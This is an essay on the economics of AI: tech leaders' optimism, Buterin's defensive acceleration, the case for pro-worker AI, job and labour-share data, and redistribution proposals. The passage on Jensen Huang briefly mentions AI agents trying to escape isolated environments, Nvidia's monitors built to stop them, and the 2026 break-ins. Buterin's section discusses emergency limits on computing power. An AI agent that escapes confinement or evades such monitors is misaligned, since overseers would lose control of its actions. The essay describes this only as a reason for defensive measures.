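He developed the idea in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he predicts that AI's greatest contribution will be "invention, not automation". He expects people to run one-person studios that design toys or furniture, or to work as "personal biologists" who devise treatments for individual patients. He also expects employment to grow over time, partly because computing power is finite. If AI can invent something very valuable, he argues, it makes little sense to spend that power on automating existing jobs. But he concedes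 that the transition will be much harder if labs that focus on automating office work take the lead.

But an employer can use the same agent to replace staff. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes both effects in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026). Using a decade of his newsletters as a guide, an AI system read a few hundred papers and made him 20 graphs, work that would have taken him weeks. Clark found this "deeply empowering". He also reports that AI has changed how many people Anthropic expects to hire in some teams. Experienced staff and young people who know the tools well have become more valuable there.

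Zuckerberg also has a commercial interest. PPC Land noted that his essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for the computing power he describes. An agent that knows all of a person's goals would be very useful to advertisers, though Zuckerberg promises a private mode that Meta can't see into.

Zuckerberg's case for safety is that everyone's agents will keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win unfairly, but if everyone had one, courts would become fairer. This argument works for lawsuits, where the two sides do much the same thing. It works less well for biological weapons, because an attacker with a new virus may need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everybody. Zuckerberg admits there is little precedent for judging this danger and suggests controlling the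 physical materials.

### Speeding up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, starts from that imbalance between attack and defence. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) replied to Andreessen that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that maximising profit won't find the right direction on its own. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands chiefly for "defensive" and "decentralised". He argued that society should speed up technologies that protect people, without giving more power to a central authority.

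In Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, he explains what goes wrong if someone drops one part of the idea:

- Without the defensive part, technology that favours attackers brings a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and never leaves.
- Without decentralisation, the authority in charge can itself be the danger. Buterin mentions the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that COVID was airborne.
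- Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

Buterin illustrates success with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the new virus in a single breath, filters clean indoor air, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people follow simple advice on masks and staying home, and the disease is gone within two months. In this future, people use better tools to act for themselves. Buterin wants AI to be a "mecha suit" for the mind, which a person wears and steers. Over time, he would connect brains and computers so closely that the superintelligence is partly human. His version of the case for speed emphasizes making people more capable more than any other version does.

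The criticism he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that if superintelligence is about six years away, nobody has time to build all these defences. He responded by proposing liability rules. Users of AI would pay for the damage they caused, and so might the owners of any equipment an AI hijacked, which would give owners a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, for example, could stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week.

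In early 2025, Buterin supported acceleration with the option of an emergency pause. He thought a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work, so a short pause at the right moment might greatly reduce risk. By November 2026, according to Dobler's *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026), he regarded attempts to slow AI as hopeless. He has since opposed "Plan C", under which safety-minded labs would race for a decisive lead and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports that he prefers wider access to open-weight models and stronger, widely distributed defences.

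Buterin's plan requires deciding which technologies are defensive, which can be difficult. Air filters clearly are, but an AI that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, attacker or defender. The plan also needs somebody to pay for air filters even when the AI is more profitable.

### Jensen Huang against the doomsayers

Nvidia's Jensen Huang became the most prominent opponent of the September 2026 warnings. He told CBS News that the world had a "0% chance" of ending by 2030 and called rivals such as Altman and Amodei "irresponsible", according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

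Huang's prediction covers about four years, so it contradicts Coxon's warning but not Hinton's estimate, which covers about thirty. Huang rejected that estimate too, telling the journalist Ezra Klein that it was "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026), in *"Enough predictions": Jensen Huang unloads on AI doomsday fears*, notes that Hinton had himself called such figures a "wild guess". Huang's objection also applies to his own figure of zero. He argues more convincingly that predictions can do harm, for example by scaring young people away from college because they expect no jobs afterwards.

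At a G20 event that month, he said governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm", not "hypothetical, theoretical harm". Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism* that Huang compared AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. Cars became safer partly because governments saw people dying and required seat belts. Waiting for actual harm, like relying on resilience, works only if people survive the first disaster. The comparison may also justify more regulation than Huang wants, since the break-ins of 2026 were actual harms.

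Huang suspects his rivals of "ulterior reasons". He told CBS that they were really asking for relief from existing laws. He thinks governments should apply those laws before they write new ones. His suspicion has some basis, because Amodei admits that companies would have legal difficulty agreeing on a pace without government help. But Amodei has also asked for compulsory audits and speed limits, which would be new legal restrictions.

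Huang is open to the same suspicion, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on and faster development means more sales. RealClearPolitics' *The Case for Optimism and the Trouble With AI Doomers* (2026) reports that he testified to a Senate committee about export controls in early December, while federal officials were investigating sales of Nvidia's chips to China. It adds that the attorney general said the company was not a target. Hong points out that Nvidia would also profit from a shift toward security, because monitoring AI agents also requires chips. Huang's financial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't determine whether they are true.

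Huang calls safety "paramount" and says that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". In late September Nvidia released software that confines AI agents to isolated environments, along with a separate monitor that can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to get out. Nvidia said these tools could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Huang therefore agrees with Amodei that AI development can go too fast, but they disagree about who should decide when it has. President Trump, who calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, sides with Huang.

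### Will people share the benefits, and accept the pace?

Andreessen responds to worries about how the gains from AI will be shared by arguing that inventors keep very little. In a passage on the website AI for Less Suffering, he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that they capture about 2% of the value their technology creates. This is a good argument against the view that all the gains from innovation go to its owners. But the finding describes past technologies and doesn't show how the other 98% is divided among everyone else. That division matters because cheaper services, such as legal advice, can't replace a salary lost to AI.

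Amodei treats access to products and the distribution of wealth as separate problems. He is fairly hopeful about access in rich countries, because markets tend to make valuable technologies cheap, as they did with mobile phones, and voters can demand treatment for everyone. He finds inequality of wealth harder. He thinks the poorest countries might get about half of the health benefits within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, and only with a huge effort. Limited access matters when estimating the harm of delay, because delaying a treatment that would reach only half of the people who need it causes half as many deaths as delaying one that would reach them all.

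Moving too fast can also delay AI's benefits. Amodei suspects that the pace he describes is near the limit of what society can absorb "without extreme turbulence", and he mentions that regulation and misplaced fears held back nuclear power even though the technology worked. If a hurried AI system caused a disaster, voters might support similar restrictions on AI for decades. Anyone who counts the lives lost in a two-year pause should also count those lost if haste leads to a ban. Accelerationists could fairly reply that exaggerated warnings provoke bans too, but a real disaster would probably persuade more people.

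In *The AI Future*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that people who believe in a coming utopia may wait for others to deliver it, while those who expect doom feel powerless. He favours pilot programmes and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

Zuckerberg, at least, seems to know that companies have to win consent. He reports that in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a large data centre, teachers received a $50,000 bonus this year from the extra tax revenue. The bonus may well make the data centre popular there, but it doesn't help an office worker in another state who loses a job to the AI running in it.

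## The case for steering AI to complement workers

Workers who lose their jobs to AI have little say over what happens to the money it generates. Several prominent economists therefore want to act before jobs are lost, when developers decide what to build and employers decide what to buy. They want more AI that complements labour and less that substitutes for it. They think this would spread the gains more widely, and some think it would also make the gains larger.

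### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether its answers to questions could pass for a person's. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that many researchers have made imitation their goal ever since, and that achieving it could leave most people with very little power.

Brynjolfsson argues that workers can bargain for decent pay and some say in decisions only while employers need them. If machines can do the same jobs, wealth collects among the machines' owners, who tend to gain political influence as a result. A government could still tax the owners and pay everyone else, but the recipients would have nothing to bargain with if the owners later wanted the payments to stop. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap because people without power would have no way to improve their position.

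Until now, workers' knowledge has helped protect them from this. No employer can own the know-how in a nurse's head, and no one person knows enough to run even a medium-sized business alone. Once a machine has learned what workers know, its owner can copy that knowledge, sell it or keep it from others.

Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a warning. Economists said that trade would enrich countries as a whole and that governments could compensate the workers it hurt. The winners then gained influence and went back on the promise to compensate workers, which helped fuel a populist backlash.

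He also thinks imitation is a poor way to get rich. Suppose Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines that did every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours, because most of what people value today didn't exist. Similarly, Jeff Bezos would have gained little by putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops. Amazon made its money by changing how people find and buy books.

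The Greek example shows that new goods matter more than cheaper versions of old ones, but not that people have to invent or produce the new goods. Daedalus's machines could only do jobs that already existed, while Amodei and Zuckerberg expect AI to do the inventing too.

Another of Brynjolfsson's examples shows that augmentation is hard to separate from automation. He points out that an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. But a bulldozer also does the work of many people with shovels, so it augments its driver and replaces the rest of the crew. He concedes in a footnote that the distinction is clear in theory but "can be trickier in practice".

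### What counts as pro-worker

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) calls a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. All three are economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are Nobel laureates, and David Autor is known for his studies of how computers changed work.

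In their account, expertise pays well only if somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards keep people safe, but almost any adult can learn the job in one to three days, and it typically pays around $40,000 a year in the United States. Air traffic controllers do similar work for aircraft, but they need years of training and typically earn about $145,000.

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay is $79,000. The first gives an untrained person exact instructions. This saves airlines money but removes their reason to pay for a mechanic's training. The second advises trained mechanics on difficult faults and fills in their paperwork. It lets them do harder repairs, but it also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, and it is the only one that is unambiguously good for workers,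 because the field is growing and has very few experts to displace.

They generalise this into five kinds of technology, which they illustrate mostly with electricians.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
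| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood-oxygen meter that a technician can use | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Task-creating | Fibre optics and computer networks | Rises | Rises | Yes |

The economist Joshua Gans finds this classification perverse. He points out that teaching literacy levels expertise and must have reduced the advantage of the few who could already read. By the same reasoning, universal schooling would not count as clearly pro-worker, though he doubts that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson believe that.

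Gans is right that a definition built on scarcity gives great weight to people who already have a skill. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate him by saying that a technology can fail their test and still be desirable. They acknowledge that ride-hailing apps lowered taxi drivers' relative pay while opening the trade to far more people. They also recommend loosening professional licences so that nurses with AI tools can do more of what doctors do. That is sensible, but it would level expertise, so their definition can't be the only guide to their policies.

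Steering AI is also difficult because employers can use similar technology to help workers or to control them. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners, developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It explains tasks, shows how to remove a stain and checks the finished work. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little as technology, and they can't predict whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. An official who inspected only the software would have trouble telling which was pro-worker.

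### A ten-task economy

A small model makes it easier to see when automation lowers wages. Suppose a country's output depends on ten equally important tasks, combined in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = x<sub>1</sub><sup>0.1</sup> × x<sub>2</sub><sup>0.1</sup> × … × x<sub>10</sub><sup>0.1</sup>

Y is output, and each x is the amount of one task that gets done. In a competitive market, each of the ten tasks then earns a tenth of all income, so if people do eight tasks and machines do two, labour's share is 80%.

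If machines take over two of the people's tasks, labour's share of output falls from 80% to 60%. The average wage is labour's share of output divided by the number of workers. With the same number of workers, it therefore rises only if output grows by more than a third (0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33).

Output may well grow by less. Suppose the country has 100 workers and 100 machines, and a machine does a task as well as a person. At first, eight tasks have 12.5 workers each and two have 50 machines each. After two more tasks are automated, six have about 17 workers each and four have 25 machines each. This more even spread raises output by 19%, but wages fall by 11%, and the income of the machines' owners more than doubles. Firms would still choose to automate, because a machine would cost two thirds as much as a worker.

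A tool that instead doubles what workers produce in all eight of their original tasks raises output by a factor of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 74%. Labour's share stays at 80%, so wages rise by the same percentage.

| Change | Labour's share | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 100 | 100 |
| Automate two tasks, with 100 workers and 100 machines | 60% | 119 | 89 |
| Automate two tasks, with output up by a third | 60% | 133 | 100 |
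| Double workers' productivity in eight tasks | 80% | 174 | 174 |

New tasks can undo the effect of automation on labour's share. If two new human tasks make two of the machines' four tasks obsolete, people again do eight tasks out of ten and their share returns to 80%. If the new tasks are instead added to the old ones, with equal weight, people need ten of them to get back to 80%.

Acemoglu and colleagues think the creation of new tasks is the main reason two centuries of automation haven't driven labour's share of income towards zero. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in a speciality that didn't exist in 1940. But new work doesn't always go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation in the United States mainly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs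 that often required more education.

The model also makes augmentation look better for workers than it is, because it treats the economy as one large market. Within a single occupation, a tool that helps every worker can still put many of them out of work. Suppose translators with AI each produce twice as much and the price of a translation halves. If demand has an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 2<sup>0.5</sup> times as many translations, or about 41% more. With output per translator doubled, employment falls to 1.41/2 of its old level, a drop of about 29%. With an elasticity of 2, customers would buy four times as many translations and the number of translators would double. Demand for air travel was elastic enough that airlines hired more pilots even though jet engines let each one carry passengers much further per hour.

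Whether a tool complements workers therefore depends partly on customers, whom no engineer controls.

### Why firms might choose the wrong tools

Acemoglu and colleagues think incentives, rather than technical obstacles, explain why companies aren't already buying more pro-worker AI despite its potential value. They argue that AI is often better suited to helping people than to replacing them, because a tool that works alone must be nearly flawless, while one that advises people can be useful even if it sometimes errs. A stethoscope, for example, improves a doctor's diagnosis without being able to make one.

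One of their explanations concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, for example because a profitable product depends on their knowledge. A worker might earn $30 an hour but produce and earn only $20 an hour in another job, while a machine that does the same work costs $25 an hour. If the firm replaces the worker, it gains $5 an hour and the worker loses $10. The country is $5 poorer because it spends $25 on the machine to free labour worth $20. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at such well-paid tasks.

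Brynjolfsson adds that firms train too few of their staff to work with AI because competitors may hire them away. Job losses also lead to crime and addiction in the surrounding community, and the firm that cuts the jobs doesn't pay for that harm.

Acemoglu places much of the blame on the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually defined as AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work. *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d'intelligence artificielle générale* (Acemoglu, 2026), a French translation of one of his essays, describes this pursuit as obsessive, and MIT Sloan reports that he called the ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI". He told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to AGI. Companies that have promised investors such gains therefore have a reason to keep pursuing it.

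These explanations are plausible, but evidence that companies build too little pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how much investment goes into each kind, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Brynjolfsson published a short statement on AI and the economy with his fellow organisers, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who was on leave at Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed by then, sixteen of them Nobel laureates. Later that week, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* put the number at nearly 2,000.

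The signatories say AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They say the results could include large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject and "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

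The Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson among the signatories. Paul Krugman, on the left, also signed, as did Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson, on the right. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too. Bengio, who also warns of extinction, signed and called for "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to the market.

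The statement's brevity made broad agreement easier, as it had for the one-sentence warning of 2023. The statement names no tax, law or programme, and Noah Smith, an economics blogger, refused to sign partly for that reason. He wrote on Noahpinion that he might be associated with policies the organisers announced later. He also quoted Acemoglu, who had declined to sign the first version and then helped to revise it. Smith suspected that Acemoglu had contributed the words about steering.

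### Can anyone steer a technology?

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied to the statement with "You must be kidding". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. In response to critics, Acemoglu argued that the industry's present course is itself a choice. In his view, companies trying to build AGI are really pursuing "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

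In an earlier essay, Cochrane quotes Acemoglu as an example of "the kind of thinking I argue against". The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reproduces part of that essay.

Cochrane set out his case at length on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He expects AI to be one of the defining technologies of the age, and thinks people who lose jobs to it will find others, as farmers did after the tractor. He argues that an economist who wants regulation should first identify a market failure, then show that government could fix it without making matters worse, and he thinks the signatories did neither. Cunningham, one of the organisers, had said "We are driving in the fog", and Cochrane finds it absurd to demand steering from people who admit they can't see.

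He also fears regulatory capture, and not only by AI companies. Taxi companies tried to stop Uber, and Uber drivers may want protection from driverless cars.

Smith objects that no one can reliably predict how a new technology will affect jobs. James Watt couldn't have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, so he couldn't have known whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Hinton once predicted that AI would soon make human radiologists unnecessary, but their hiring and pay boomed. Smith thinks a panel of experts would predict no better than Hinton and would hand out rewards and penalties almost at random.

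Andrew McAfee, who has co-written several books with Brynjolfsson, shares some of these worries. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objects to regulating effects before anyone knows what they are. In his rewritten version of the letter, he asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build the ability to respond quickly when problems appear. A reader replied that Congress had yet to do anything about social media's harm to children, so waiting for problems would probably mean doing nothing.

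Cochrane's complaint about market failure is a fair criticism of the statement, but not of the research behind it. Brynjolfsson identifies uncompensated training and damage to communities, and Acemoglu and colleagues identify automation that is profitable for a firm only because it cuts well-paid workers' earnings. All of these are market failures in the ordinary economic sense, though nobody has measured how large they are for AI.

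Smith's argument is strongest against officials who would approve or forbid particular inventions. It is weaker against a change in taxes, which lets firms find out where people are useful. Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives for this reason. The radiologists are also a problem for Acemoglu, because if a tool that many people expected to replace workers ended up complementing them, developers' intentions may matter less than he thinks.

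History doesn't settle whether governments can steer technology. Even Cochrane grants that government orders for mRNA vaccines were a great success. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2009 American law that paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. About 10% of hospitals had such records beforehand, and nearly all had them within a decade. These cases show that a government can speed up a technology whose purpose it understands. It is much harder to choose in advance which version of a general technology will raise wages.

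### The levers

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine directions for policy. They range from tax reform to protection for workers whose expertise companies use to train AI.

**Taxes on labour and equipment.** Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit. One employs a thousand people, and the government collects income and payroll taxes on their wages. The other employs nobody, so it generates much less tax revenue. American law also taxes investment gains more lightly than wages. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Acemoglu and colleagues would set the same marginal tax rate for hiring and training people as for buying equipment or software.

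This is probably their best proposal, because it removes an existing bias and doesn't require anyone to classify inventions. But if a government equalises rates by taxing machinery more, tools that help workers, such as the electric cable stripper, become more expensive along with machines that replace them, such as the cable-laying robot. Cutting payroll taxes would avoid that, but the government would have to replace the revenue.

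The American government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues want some of this money to go into designing AI that works well with people. This research is needed because studies find that some pairings of people and AI do better than either alone, while others do worse than the person or the machine alone. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest prize competitions so that officials needn't pick the winning design. But private investors spend many times as much as the government, so public grants can fill neglected gaps more easily than they can redirect the industry.

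**Procurement.** Governments have more influence as customers. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health care, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Officials could buy tools that help teachers and nurses, and set what public insurance pays for care that nurses give with AI support. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are helping to develop one such tool, which would use short quizzes to identify where each pupil is struggling and suggest groups and lesson plans to the teacher. They intend to evaluate it first in a large Indian state. But a school short of money could use the software to employ fewer teachers, so the contract would also have to cover staffing.

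**Consulting workers.** Acemoglu and colleagues want unions and other organisations to have a voice in how employers use AI, and they want safety rules to limit intrusive surveillance. They describe a call-centre company in Colombia that has used AI to watch employees at home through cameras, record them as "idle" if they stop typing, and send managers pictures of anyone eating at their desk. Workers are well placed to notice when a helpful assistant is becoming a way to control them. But they may also resist tools that would help newcomers compete with them, which is a version of Cochrane's worry about protecting incumbents.

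Acemoglu proposed a shorter list of policies in a July 2026 essay. 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026) summarises the list, which includes equal tax rates on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising to weaken monopolies, and markets in which experts can sell high-quality data. But he considers a change of outlook more important than any "silver bullet policy", according to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026).

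Gans thinks such lists collect policies economists already liked without tying each to a specific failure. That criticism is unfair to the tax proposal, which addresses a bias its supporters can measure. It is fairer to the calls for more competition and more government expertise, which would be useful whether or not companies automate too much. From the left, Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against an attack in The Economist but calls his proposals "all too vague".

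### What has happened to workers so far

The best-known workplace study of an AI assistant is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced the tool in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Beginners gained most, while the most experienced agents worked only a little faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. In the terms of Acemoglu and colleagues, the tool levelled expertise, but the study couldn't show what would happen to experienced agents' pay once beginners nearly matched them.

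Riders on a Chinese delivery platform often have to phone customers to get into buildings, so riders with hearing impairments used to complete fewer orders and get worse reviews. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that converts between speech and text. The gap in reviews closed, and the riders with hearing impairments went on to outperform the others, as expected given their greater experience. The tool may have worked so well because it removed one obstacle and left the rest of the job to the rider.

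Gains like these don't show whether AI is creating or destroying jobs overall. The most worrying figures concern young people. A dashboard that Brynjolfsson runs with the payroll company ADP, covering 4.6 million workers, shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4% a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, that employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total headcount.

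National figures show much less disruption. Smith points out that American employment rates for people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT, and that the rate for young graduates has barely changed. He also cites a study in which companies that adopted AI hired more than others in their industry. But AI may not have caused the hiring, because growing companies may be more likely to buy new tools.

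Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, Fortune reported in December. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. Neither number fully measures AI's effect. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and a layoff count leaves out graduates who were never hired.

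These findings are compatible. Employers in a few occupations could hire fewer beginners while the people they turn away find work elsewhere, leaving the national rate unchanged. Some of those beginners would earn less than they had expected, which an employment rate doesn't measure. The Turing Trap is mainly a prediction about pay and bargaining power, so steady employment is only modest evidence against it.

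Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, described in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth.

### If AI can do every task

Acemoglu's programme assumes that people will remain useful for a long time. In his July essay he estimates that AI will be able to replace people fully in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He recalls that a speech-recognition program reached 95% accuracy in 1997, yet consumers gained almost nothing from the technology for two decades. The example shows that a program can be capable long before it becomes a useful product. It is weaker evidence that people will remain useful in software, where AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, though people still direct and check the work.

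The ten-task model shows what happens if he is wrong. When people do eight tasks, a tool that doubles their productivity raises output by 74%. When they do only one, the same tool multiplies output by 2<sup>0.1</sup>, a rise of about 7%, and labour's share is 10%. Wages could still be higher than at the start if output had grown more than eightfold. But once machines can do the last task too, AI has no human work left to complement, and if a machine can do an hour's work for $2, few employers will pay a person much more than that.

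One reply is that some work would remain even then. If computing power is scarce, owners will use it where it is most valuable and leave other tasks to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and Zuckerberg relies on something like it. Under this principle, people could still find work, but the pay might be too low to live on and would fall as computing became cheaper. Work that customers want a person to do would pay better. Brynjolfsson notes that a radiologist's job includes comforting worried patients, and many patients might refuse comfort from a machine even if it chose its words perfectly.

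Acemoglu and colleagues reply mainly that AGI is distant and that nobody should plan as if it were certain. People can use the prospect of AGI to argue against almost any long-term investment, including a young person's education. If AGI doesn't arrive, a country that neglected its workers will have done so for nothing. Even if machines replaced nurses after ten years, tools that help nurses would be worth having until then.

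This is a good reason to build such tools, but not to rely on them alone. Brynjolfsson's own argument suggests that if workers lose bargaining power as machines learn their jobs, they should secure a lasting claim on the gains while employers still need them.

A respondent to Acemoglu in Boston Review borrowed his comparison with climate change. Governments try to reduce emissions, but they also prepare for higher temperatures in case that fails. Redirecting AI corresponds only to reducing emissions. The respondent asked what would happen if the effort fell short and 15% or 20% of people were out of work, and whether redistribution could support them.

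## The case for deciding who gets the gains

Redistribution could support people who lose their jobs to AI, but only if somebody arranges it and there is money for it. Some economists and politicians treat this as the main issue. They care more about who owns a machine than about which tasks it does.

Suppose a company buys software for an accounts department of ten people. Steering AI means influencing what AI developers build and how employers use it, which affects whether the software helps all ten or replaces nine. Distribution is about who gets the nine salaries if those workers are replaced, and that can change even if the software stays the same.

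The two aims can conflict. A tax on robots raises money only when companies buy robots, so if companies respond by hiring people instead, there is less revenue to share. Many people still want both. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released the economists' statement in July, Brynjolfsson asked for AI that complements people and for "prosperity for the many, not just the few". Agrawal said that whether AI raises living standards or "severely concentrates wealth" depends on how people redesign their political and economic systems now.

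### Workers' share of American income

Labour's share of income was falling long before ChatGPT. Workers in American businesses outside farming received 66.2% of income at the end of 1960, mostly 54% to 57% after 2010, and 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Their share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

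A different official measure, which divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. The bureau's 52.8% isn't comparable because it covers a smaller part of the economy and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own labour.

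AI can't explain most of the decline since 1960, because roughly nine of the thirteen percentage points had already been lost by the 2010s. GDN Online attributes the decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation.

The bureau's figures also suggest that automation did little to cause the latest drop. Labour's share falls when prices rise faster than the labour cost of each unit of output. Over the year to the second quarter, hourly pay in American business rose 3.5% and output per hour rose 2.1%, so the labour cost of a unit of output rose about 1.4%, while its price rose 4.7%. Labour's share therefore shrank by about 3%, or between one and two percentage points.

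If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would probably jump and hours worked would fall. But outside farming, productivity grew by 2.2%, close to its average since 1947, and hours rose slightly. Prices simply rose faster than pay. AI may have contributed in other ways, for instance by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power, but the official figures don't show these effects separately.

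Other evidence suggests that AI has played a small role so far. The economist Gregory Daco says that the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). In his speech as a Federal Reserve governor, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) found little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy.

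The case for redistribution depends on who would benefit if AI shifted more income from workers to owners, whether or not AI caused the fall. Barr notes that the poorer half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the richest tenth hold 59%. If $1 trillion in AI profits went to people in proportion to their wealth, members of the richest tenth would get about $17,000 each and members of the poorer half less than $180. The real split would probably be more unequal, because families with little wealth tend to hold it in homes and cars, while AI profits go to shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* that Goldman Sachs draws a similar conclusion, and adds that most Americans don't own enough capital to benefit.

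The size of these profits depends partly on competition. Barr describes one future where AI is a cheap commodity and customers get most of the benefit. In another, a few companies dominate because building AI takes huge amounts of data and computing power, and their AI helps them build better AI. A public claim on AI profits would be worth a great deal in the second future and little in the first, where people would need it less.

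### Who would pay and who would receive

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on profits or capital | Mainly shareholders, though companies may pass some of the cost on to workers and customers | Whoever the government chooses |
| Taxes on the use of AI or on data centres | AI companies, and their customers if prices rise | Whoever the government chooses |
| Basic income | Whoever pays the taxes that fund it | Everyone |
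| Public ownership of shares | Existing shareholders if companies must hand shares over, taxpayers if the government buys them | The public, through a fund |
| Company pledges | The company's shareholders | Whoever the company names |

Several taxes were under discussion in Washington by June 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* mentions Senator Elizabeth Warren's planned tax on data centres and Senator Ron Wyden's levy on technology companies, which would pay for programmes for displaced workers. Representative Greg Casar proposed taxing tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. A token tax would raise money even from unprofitable companies, but it would tax AI that assists a nurse at the same rate as AI that replaces one.

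Basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Its supporters also need a way to raise the money.

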